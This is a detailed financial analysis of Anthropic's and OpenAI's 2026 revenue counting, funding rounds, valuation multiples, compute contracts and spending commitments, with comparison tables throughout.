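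Rolfes had been harsher in April, when he told Morningstar, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, that neither company was reporting recurring revenue on a basis that "would survive a Big Four audit". He seems to have been too pessimistic about Anthropic, at least on gross counting. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the company counts cloud sales gross in its S-1, which has to include audited annual accounts. The run rate itself is still unaudited. Axios expected the SEC to release its correspondence with Anthropic, which should include the company's justification for counting gross.

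### Two different claims about $8 billion

Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, disputed Anthropic's revenue figures in an April memo to employees, which The Verge reported. She wrote that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. She objected partly to Anthropic's reporting of gross revenue from sales through Google and Amazon. She put the excess at about $8 billion, which would cut Anthropic's run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, just below OpenAI's roughly $24 billion.

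Albergotti had reported an $8 billion figure in Semafor on 10 April, but his source gave it as the most that OpenAI would add to its own run rate by switching to gross revenue. Dresser wanted to subtract $8 billion from Anthropic's run rate.

| April 2026 run rates | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company counted | $30 billion | $24 billion | Anthropic by $6 billion |
| Both net, using Dresser's figure | $22 billion | $24 billion | OpenAI by $2 billion |
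| Both gross, using the Semafor figure | $30 billion | Up to $32 billion | OpenAI by up to $2 billion |

Either adjustment can put OpenAI narrowly ahead, as Albergotti also concluded. Making both would be a mistake because it would compare Anthropic's net revenue ($22 billion) with OpenAI's gross revenue ($32 billion).

Dresser's version is harder to believe. If half of Anthropic's $30 billion came through cloud companies, reseller accounting alone would explain her number only if they kept $8 billion of that $15 billion. That is 53 cents of every dollar, more than Anthropic would have kept. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would reduce its revenue by only 6% to 10%, which implies that the cloud companies keep 12 to 20 cents, much more like a reseller's commission. These estimates use a marketplace share from later in the year, and Axios' source may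 well have been on Anthropic's side, just as Dresser was on OpenAI's.

The Semafor figure is easier to accept. If OpenAI leaves out 80 cents of every dollar of partner sales, and that comes to $8 billion, then partner sales total $10 billion and OpenAI counts $2 billion of them. The two claims appeared within days of each other, and one may be a garbled version of the other.

OpenAI may again have to decide which company is the principal in a sale if it sells more through Amazon's cloud. Dresser complained in the memo that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had limited its reach among businesses, and Amazon had just announced its own large investment in OpenAI.

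### The May comparison, counted both ways

By late May, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was too large for differences in accounting to reverse. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* put OpenAI's run rate at roughly $30 billion and Anthropic's at nearly $45 billion. The table uses the $47 billion figure that Anthropic announced with the round.

| Late May 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
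|---|---|---|---|
| As each company counted | $47 billion | $30 billion | $17 billion |
| Both net, cutting Anthropic by 6% to 10% | $42–44 billion | $30 billion | $12–14 billion |
| Both net, cutting Anthropic by Dresser's 27% | $34.5 billion | $30 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Both gross, adding $8 billion to OpenAI | $47 billion | $38 billion | $9 billion |
| Both gross, with OpenAI's partner sales growing in line with the rest | $47 billion | $40 billion | $7 billion |

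Dresser's 27% estimate gives Anthropic the smallest lead and is the least plausible. The $30 billion figure for OpenAI may be slightly high, because its second-quarter revenue annualizes to only about $27 billion.

### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In December 2025 Amodei told a Fortune journalist that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's "a year from now", as Fortune (2026) recalled the week after the round. It took about half that time, though the date depends on the measure:

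| Measure | Anthropic first ahead |
|---|---|
| Run rates, as each company counted | By early April 2026 |
| Run rates, both gross or both net | Between mid-April and late May 2026, on the $8 billion estimates |
| Revenue for a whole quarter | April to June 2026 |

OpenAI still led for the first quarter as a whole, with revenue of about $5.7 billion, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic's, according to a 21 May report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*. This is consistent with the April run rates because a quarterly total counts all three months equally. Anthropic's annualized sales averaged $19 billion over the quarter but had reached about $30 billion by the end of it, while OpenAI's barely changed.

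Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion. OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). No single adjustment in the dispute closes that gap. Cutting Anthropic's revenue by Dresser's 27% would leave $8.5 billion, still above OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Adding a quarter's worth of the Semafor figure to OpenAI's revenue would bring it to about $8.7 billion, still well below Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

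The two companies reached these totals with different customers. According to InterCapital, businesses accounted for about 85% of Anthropic's revenue in May, while OpenAI's came mostly from consumers. OpenAI's business revenue then doubled between the second and third quarters and now makes up about half of its total, according to 凤凰网.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the quarterly increase in dollars also shrank for the first time, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

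The slowdown was probably sharper than those figures suggest, because most of the increase had already happened by the end of June. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September. The run rate averaged $67.8 billion over the third quarter, so if sales rose steadily, it was about $65 billion at the start of July, almost the same figure as the straight line through April and May gave. On that estimate, Anthropic's annual pace rose by about $34 billion in the second quarter and by only $6 billion or $7 billion in the third.

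Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52%. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed mainly because Claude had lost ground to competitors. He writes that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model that summer, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, but these are hard to test because Anthropic began commercial sales only in 2023.

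OpenAI's results fit the explanation about competition. New models and aggressive price cuts helped its third-quarter revenue rise nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI grew about as fast as Anthropic for the first time in 2026.

Anthropic has since retaken the lead. It reported a run rate of about $81 billion for the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, more than it added in the third quarter by the estimate above. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

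| 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $30 billion | $24 billion | 1.25 |
| Late May | $47 billion | $30 billion | 1.6 |
| End of September | $71 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| End of October | $81 billion | About $50 billion, if flat | 1.6 |

One good month is weak evidence of a full year's revenue, because a run rate assumes that the month's pace will continue. Anthropic warned in the same filing that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

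### How dependable the revenue is

Anthropic's five largest customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average, so losing one of them would cost Anthropic about 5% of sales. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million.

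Much of the growth came from customers who were already buying. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, as a group, now spend about nine times what they spent then. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times its level a year before, so if both measures cover similar periods, those customers account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue. Most of them could reduce their spending as quickly as they increased it.

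Few customers have committed to keep buying. According to Kahn, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than its sales for the quarter just ended.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. The estimate covers everything those customers paid, some of which may have been for permitted uses, but Anthropic loses all of that revenue if it closes their accounts. The run rate can include such customers too. Cutting the May figure by 10% for net counting and then by 7% for these customers leaves about $39 billion, which was still ahead of OpenAI.

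Anthropic has been trying to make its sales more predictable by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. Such contracts would make the run rate a better guide to a year's revenue, since these customers can't just stop spending after a busy month.

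## The $965 billion valuation against OpenAI's $852 billion

In late May, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about 1.6 times OpenAI's, but its valuation was only 13% higher. On those figures, investors paid much more for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue than for each dollar of Anthropic's. Most of that difference disappears after adjusting for how the two companies count revenue and how much cash each round added.

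### OpenAI's $122 billion round

OpenAI raised the money in two stages. On 27 February, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), it announced $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) closed the round at $122 billion, with a post-money valuation of $852 billion. That is $730 billion plus $122 billion, so the investors who joined in March paid the February price.

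The last $12 billion came from Microsoft, investment firms and individuals. Wealthy bank customers put in more than $3 billion, the first time OpenAI had raised money through banks from individuals. Three of the four Series H leads also invested in OpenAI's round, as did Coatue, D1, MGX and Temasek, which means many of the same investors accepted both valuations.

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital" and did not receive it all at once. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI therefore received at most $87 billion at the close. It gave no payment dates for the $60 billion from Nvidia and SoftBank. If those two paid nothing at the close and other investors paid the rest of the $87 billion, OpenAI started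 with $27 billion.

### The two rounds side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price announced | 27 February 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Round closed | 31 March 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Amount | $122 billion | $65 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $730 billion | $900 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Share of the company sold, by the simple method | 14.3% | 6.7% |
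| Conditional money in the total | $35 billion | None disclosed |
| Run rate at the time | $24 billion | $47 billion |

Pre-money valuations compare the two businesses better, because OpenAI's post-money figure includes almost twice as much new cash as Anthropic's. On that basis, Anthropic was ahead by 23% instead of 13%.

The companies also treated conditional money differently. OpenAI included Amazon's conditional $35 billion in its total, and without it the post-money valuation would have been $817 billion. Anthropic left out the conditional part of its April agreements, up to $45 billion of which remained after Amazon's Series H purchase. If Anthropic had included that money, assuming it was all invested at the May share price, it could have announced a $110 billion round at a $1.01 trillion valuation.

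Investors with no other business at stake also invested more at Anthropic's price than at OpenAI's. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing to OpenAI, and SoftBank is its partner in building data centres. The other investors in OpenAI's round, including Microsoft, contributed $12 billion. Anthropic raised roughly $40 billion at full price from investors other than cloud companies and memory makers, though the exact figure depends on how much the memory makers invested.

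### What investors paid for a dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue or run rate. OpenAI said in March that it was bringing in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The headline multiples are:

- Anthropic: $965 billion ÷ $47 billion = 20.5
- OpenAI: $852 billion ÷ $24 billion = 35.5

OpenAI leaves much of its partners' sales out of its revenue, while Anthropic counts them in full. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* puts OpenAI's February run rate at $25 billion by the company's own method, or about $35 billion with the usage that Microsoft's cloud resells. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, OpenAI made a similar adjustment for investors later in the year, raising a $50 billion run rate to $70 billion so that they could compare the company with Anthropic. Both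 adjustments add 40%. The same increase would raise the March figure from $24 billion to $33.6 billion.

| Method | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, May |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money, as each company counts revenue | 35.5 | 20.5 |
| Post-money, both net | 35.5 | 21.8–22.8 |
| Post-money, both gross | 25.4 | 20.5 |
| Pre-money, both gross | 21.7 | 19.1 |
| Post-money, on the latest full year of revenue | 65 | 108 |

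The "both net" row lowers Anthropic's run rate by 6% to 10%, the range a person familiar with its finances gave Axios. The fourth row is the fairest run-rate comparison because it uses one accounting method and removes the new cash. On that basis, OpenAI is only about 14% more expensive than Anthropic.

The last row reverses the order. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13.1 billion. Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters to March was $8.9 billion. An investor who ignored recent growth would have found Anthropic much more expensive for its revenue than OpenAI.

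Because revenue is growing so fast, the multiple also depends heavily on the date. The Decoder put OpenAI's run rate at roughly $30 billion in late May, which would lower its multiple to 28.4, or to 20.3 with partner sales counted in full. The second figure is almost identical to Anthropic's 20.5, but it divides a February price by May revenue. Anthropic's multiple also changed quickly. In late April, investors offered about $900 billion, which was 30 times the latest run rate the company had published, $30 billion. When the round closed four weeks later, they paid about 20 times revenue.

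Anthropic's valuation per dollar of revenue had fallen since February, when the Series G valued it at 27 times its $14 billion run rate. Its valuation then grew about 2.5-fold while its run rate more than tripled.

Rolfes also calculated higher multiples for Anthropic, 28 to 39 times revenue, by counting revenue net and removing sales to Amazon and Google. He had to guess how much those two companies bought, and he did not make the same deduction for OpenAI, which also sells to its investors. His multiple of 22 to 28 times estimated 2026 revenue was too high because he expected only $35 billion to $44 billion for the year. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's revenue will be about $50 billion and the multiple about 19.

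### Why the multiples might differ

Investors normally pay a higher multiple for faster growth. If a company costs 20 times its revenue and that revenue then doubles, the original price is 10 times the new revenue. Anthropic's run rate grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May, while OpenAI's grew by about half from Sacra's estimate of $20 billion. On growth alone, Anthropic should have had a much higher multiple than OpenAI.

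OpenAI was also losing far more money. By Rolfes' figures it spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and lost nearly $7 billion, before counting employees' share awards. Anthropic's operating loss for the whole first half was $693 million.

The two companies differ less in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Rolfes put OpenAI's at 33%. Anthropic spent 71 cents of each revenue dollar on computing in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, from which Rolfes inferred margins of 29% and 44%. Anthropic was therefore slightly behind OpenAI in the first quarter, and investors in May were relying on a forecast that it would pull ahead. The 29% may be too low if the 71 cents includes the cost of training new models, which companies usually count as research.

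OpenAI's best argument for a higher multiple was its consumer business. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March but only about 50 million subscribers, so most users paid nothing. If OpenAI could earn money from them through advertising, its current revenue would understate its value. OpenAI says its first advertising trial reached an annual rate of $100 million in under six weeks, and it projects $100 billion a year in advertising revenue by 2030. Rolfes doubts this, because Google needed about 17 years to reach that level and Meta about 15.

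Anthropic's main customers are businesses, which spend more per account than consumers and had been moving towards Anthropic. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models in the first quarter, against OpenAI's 27%. He reports that 41% of ChatGPT's subscribers leave within a year. But businesses that pay by usage can cut their spending at once, so Anthropic's revenue was not necessarily safer than OpenAI's.

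Spending plans affect the multiple because a company that needs more money later will sell more shares, which shrinks existing investors' stakes. If OpenAI raised another $200 billion at a pre-money valuation of $852 billion, an investor who owned 1% after the March round would own 0.81%. Rolfes reports that OpenAI expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, and did not expect positive cash flow until 2030. Anthropic was also signing very large computing contracts, but its customers' payments already covered its running costs.

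Anthropic had the advantage over OpenAI in growth, losses and cash needs, yet its multiple was no higher by any of the run-rate methods. Investors probably doubted that Anthropic could keep growing so quickly. Third-quarter results partly supported their doubt, since both companies grew by nearly 50%.

Rolfes instead argues that OpenAI was overpriced for its quality. He scores AI companies out of ten on five measures, including revenue quality and capital efficiency, and divides each valuation by the score. Anthropic scores 8.2, or $117.7 billion a point, while OpenAI scores 4.8, or $177.5 billion a point. The scores summarise his judgement of the companies, but dividing valuations by them is hard to defend because they don't account for size. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has no revenue and the lowest score of his five companies, comes out cheapest at $13.9 billion a point.

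### Why a post-money valuation is not a market price

A listed company's share price reflects the views of sellers as well as buyers, because investors who think the price is too high can sell their shares or borrow shares to sell. In a private round, investors who dislike the price stay out, so the price reflects only the buyers' views. The secondary market allows some selling, but the valuations it implied for Anthropic in April differed by more than $300 billion.

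A post-money valuation also applies the price of the newest shares to older shares with weaker rights. Suppose a company has 90 common shares and sells 10 preferred shares at $10 each, with a right to be repaid first. Its post-money valuation is $1,000. Now suppose someone will buy the company for either $1,200 or $80, with equal chances:

- At $1,200, all 100 shares receive $12.
- At $80, the preferred shares receive $8 each and the common shares receive nothing.
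- On average, a preferred share is worth $10 and a common share $6.

The whole company is worth 10 × $10 plus 90 × $6, or $640. The new investors paid a fair price for their own shares, but the $1,000 headline valuation is 56% too high because it values every common share at $10.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, made this kind of calculation for 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the financial terms of each class of shares from legal filings, used a valuation model to estimate each class's fair value, and added up the results. The reported valuations were on average 48% above these estimates, and 14 were more than double.

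Some investors had much stronger protection than a right to their money back. In the working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return in an IPO, 24% had let them block an IPO at a low price, and 32% had agreed to repay them before all other investors. Some companies had granted more than one of these rights. After the adjustments, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that all 116 companies in an earlier version of the paper were overvalued.

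The study does not justify dividing Anthropic's $965 billion by 1.48 to get an estimate of $652 billion. Forge's record of the Series H shows a simple one-times preference that ranks equally with the earlier preferred shares, without the extra rights that inflated many of the valuations in the study. An IPO guarantee could be in a separate agreement, but investors competing for places in the round had little leverage to demand one.

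A simple preference still makes a new share worth a little more than a common share. Suppose investors saw a 5% chance that Anthropic would collapse before listing, with the new preferred holders repaid in full and everyone else left with nothing. The other shares would then be worth 5% less than $589.01, or about $560, and the whole company would be worth about $920 billion, $45 billion below the headline valuation. This example overstates the effect, because earlier preferred holders would also get money back. The preference was also due to end at the IPO, which investors already expected within months.

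The same objection applies to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. How much it matters depends on the rights attached to the shares OpenAI sold in March, which the company did not describe when it announced the round.

### Was Anthropic the most valuable AI startup?

Quartz (2026) reported that the Series H made Anthropic the world's most valuable AI startup. Anthropic did not describe itself that way in its announcement, and the claim needs two qualifications.

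First, the prices came from different dates. OpenAI had agreed its price by 27 February, three months before Anthropic announced the Series H. Anthropic's own valuation had more than doubled since February, so a February price is a poor guide to what investors would have paid for OpenAI in late May. OpenAI's run rate had also grown by a quarter since its round closed. If its pre-money valuation had grown by the same proportion, a new round would have started from about $1.03 trillion, including the cash from March. But investors could equally have lowered OpenAI's valuation because Anthropic was taking its business customers. Anthropic had the higher latest valuation, but investors might not have valued it above OpenAI on the same day.

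Second, SpaceX, which owns xAI, was valued higher, at about $1.25 trillion. Whether SpaceX counts as an AI startup depends on the definition. Rolfes attributes only $250 billion of its valuation to xAI, and most of the rest came from rockets and satellite internet. Anthropic had the highest headline valuation among private companies whose main business was AI.

### OpenAI's next round

OpenAI filed a confidential draft S-1 on 8 June, eleven days after the Series H and a week after Anthropic's filing, according to Rolfes. It had already been planning to file, so the timing does not prove that Anthropic pushed it to do so. Chief executive Sam Altman later said OpenAI would not list in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*, and the company went back to private investors.

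In September, OpenAI began seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Demand fell short, according to Financial Times reporting that Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. By the end of October, OpenAI had cut its target to as much as $20 billion, and some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. The new valuation was $1.25 trillion including the new money, and Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). In May, by contrast, Anthropic had raised more than twice the $30 billion it had reportedly planned.

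Investors sent OpenAI the first $11 billion on 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the figure at $15 billion, citing CNBC. But on 1 December the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. OpenAI's latest valuation is therefore $1.25 trillion, but investors have so far bought only about 1% of the company at that price.

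*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the weak demand to heavy spending, unclear accounts and competition from Anthropic's shares. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI also damaged investors' trust by letting them use the $70 billion run rate, then acknowledging that its own method gave $50 billion. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO.

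OpenAI's valuation has held up better than those reports suggest. If the round reaches $20 billion, OpenAI's pre-money valuation will be $1.23 trillion, 44% above its $852 billion valuation in March. Anthropic's IPO price was 41% above its Series H price, after adjusting for an apparent ten-for-one share split. OpenAI's gain per share may be smaller than 44% because it has probably issued shares to employees since March.

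The multiples have stayed close too. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times its own $50 billion run rate, or about 18 times the $70 billion run rate that includes partner sales in full. Anthropic's IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion was 18.5 times its $81 billion run rate at the end of October.

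## What the money was for and how much has been spent

Anthropic gave three uses for the Series H: safety and interpretability research, compute, and products and partnerships. It did not say in May how much of the $65 billion would go to each, and no breakdown has emerged from the S-1 since. The S-1 lists possible uses for the IPO money, including infrastructure, operating costs and staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic's accounts show that compute costs more than all its other expenses combined, and that it had probably spent none of the round by the end of September.

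### Safety and interpretability research

Interpretability researchers might find a pattern inside a model that appears when the model writes something false, then suppress that pattern and see whether the answers change. These experiments need researchers and computing time on the same kinds of chips used to serve customers.

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as one expense, which Sacra notes covers more than answering customers' requests. That total can include interpretability experiments, training runs and bug fixes for customers, so the spending on each is hard to find in the accounts.

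The best public estimate of how Anthropic divides its spending is for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports of Anthropic's finances to estimate that year's expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate. The training figure also does not distinguish safety experiments from work to make models more capable.

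### The compute contracts

The table shows the largest contracts with known prices. Google's AI chips are called tensor processing units, or TPUs.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to five gigawatts, using Amazon's Trainium chips | Announced as more than $100 billion | Ten years |
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | $125.2 billion | Five years |
| Google | Cloud capacity and hosting | About $121.3 billion | Up to ten years |
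| SpaceX | Capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 |

Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom is for five gigawatts of TPU capacity, with deliveries starting in 2027. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Colossus 1 uses 300 megawatts and has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Five gigawatts is about 17 times the power Colossus 1 uses.

The SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year, almost a third of the $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced with the round. The whole $65 billion would cover that contract for four years and four months. Anthropic also pays SpaceX more per year than it has promised Amazon on average, probably because the SpaceX chips were already running, while suppliers still have to build much of the other capacity.

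SpaceX made the price public in its IPO prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment at any time is only about $3.75 billion. But SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, can also withdraw the capacity within three months.

Anthropic has also signed smaller deals. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has a contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion. TeraWulf, a data centre company, is leasing Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery starting in late 2027. According to Nolan, much of Anthropic's committed spending relates to Anthropic Direct, its dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to replace expensive short-term rentals.

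### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom has agreed to accept notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent, about a third of the $125.2 billion chip lease. Anthropic can use the notes only to delay its rent. Rijo found that the agreement does not allow Broadcom to pay out any of the money in cash, though the arrangement is often described as a loan.

If the rent were spread evenly, it would be about $6.3 billion a quarter, and the notes could cover the first 20 months. At 9% interest, a full $42 billion balance would grow by about $3.9 billion in the first year. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.90 billion in five years, compared with $1.56 billion at 9%.

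Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. It had little reason to borrow at 9% when it had so much cash available. The notes are more useful as insurance in case rent comes due before Anthropic has enough revenue to cover it.

Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make much of the lease payable immediately and also limit its use of the notes, so this insurance might be unavailable when the company most needed it. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

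### Chips that lenders buy and Anthropic rents

Lenders are also paying for many of Anthropic's chips. The deals work roughly like this:

1. Banks and investment firms set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, and lend it money.
2. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to repay its lenders.
4. If the chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount, Broadcom makes up some or all of the difference.

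The last step is called residual value support. Suppose a vehicle borrows $10 billion for chips, repays $7 billion from rent and needs to sell the used chips for $3 billion. If they fetch only $1 billion, Broadcom would pay the missing $2 billion. Without that promise, lenders would have to judge for themselves what five-year-old AI chips will be worth, and they would probably charge more.

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the first of these deals, worth about $35 billion, around the time of the Series H. Smalera reports that the chips were for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A second deal followed on the day Anthropic published its S-1, as announced in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom's support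 for that deal equals the part of the debt that is repaid first.

The two deals total about $98 billion, one and a half times the Series H. The vehicles, not Anthropic, owe this money, but Anthropic has promised to pay the rent that repays it. Anthropic's published commitments include leases that have not yet begun, so adding the $98 billion to those commitments would probably count the same chips twice.

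Broadcom has taken on a lot of risk through these arrangements. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom could lose its largest expected compute customer, hold unpaid notes and owe money to the vehicles' lenders, all at once.

### Products and partnerships

The known amounts for the third use are much smaller. Anthropic committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to its Claude Partner Network, which pays for training, technical support and joint marketing with companies that help others use Claude. That amount would cover less than two and a half days of the SpaceX contract. Sacra also lists a $200 million multi-year partnership with the data company Snowflake, but does not say how much of that is a cost to Anthropic.

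New products since the round include document and presentation tools inside Claude. In September, Anthropic began merging its workplace agent, Cowork, with the ordinary chat product. Anthropic's total spending on development and sales is certainly much more than $100 million, but most of it would be salaries and computing time, which the public figures do not break down by product.

### What the accounts show

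Anthropic has published its total compute costs and its operating results. The table combines figures from the S-1 and its first amendment. The compute costs for the first two quarters are approximate because they come from Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute.

| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
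| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating expenses | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Compute cost per $1 of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

In May, Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter compute costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue and an operating profit of $559 million. It also warned that later quarters might not be profitable. The actual second-quarter operating profit was $974 million.

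Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo quotes the two main reasons from the filing: $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term compute cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under long contracts. A difference of only 13% would account for the whole loss. The SpaceX contract may make up much of the short-term compute spending, since it costs $3.75 billion a quarter and has a short notice period, but Anthropic has not said which contracts it means.

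A rough breakdown of the third quarter's other expenses is possible:

| Part of the $7.7 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donation matching | $2.0 billion |
| Employees' share awards | About $1.1 billion |
| Cloud companies' share of sales | $1.0–1.7 billion |
| Salaries and everything else | $2.9–3.6 billion |

The share awards are an inference from Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes them and non-cash donations. The cloud companies' portion is based on the 6% to 10% estimate from Axios' source. The last line includes salaries for the company's 5,300 employees, including its safety researchers. Those salaries were at most about a third of its compute spending.

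### The round against $900 billion of commitments

At the start of November, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It raised the total to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The Series H equals about 7% of the higher total.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
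|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The $65 billion round would not quite cover the first year of payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Some of that may come from contracts that Anthropic can cancel, such as SpaceX's.

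Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay for its compute commitments from late 2027 to 2030, which come to $117 billion a year. If compute still cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, two and a half times October's run rate of $81 billion.

Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will buy. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible.

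If sales stayed at October's pace of $81 billion a year, and cash costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter level of about $18 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $8 billion short in the first year and $54 billion short in each year after that. It has committed to spend far more than its present customers could pay for, so it would have to cover the gap with investors' money. The cash it held in September would last until about the start of 2030. This estimate leaves out the IPO money and the Broadcom notes, which would make the cash last longer, and any new spending contracts, which would use it up sooner.

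### How much of the $65 billion Anthropic has spent

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, for a total of about $132 billion. It also had $14.8 billion of unused credit, which is why some reports put its liquidity at $146.6 billion.

Cash from different rounds goes into the same accounts, so nobody can trace how the Series H money was spent. But if Anthropic spends its oldest money first, the whole $65 billion was still unspent in September, along with about $67 billion from other sources.

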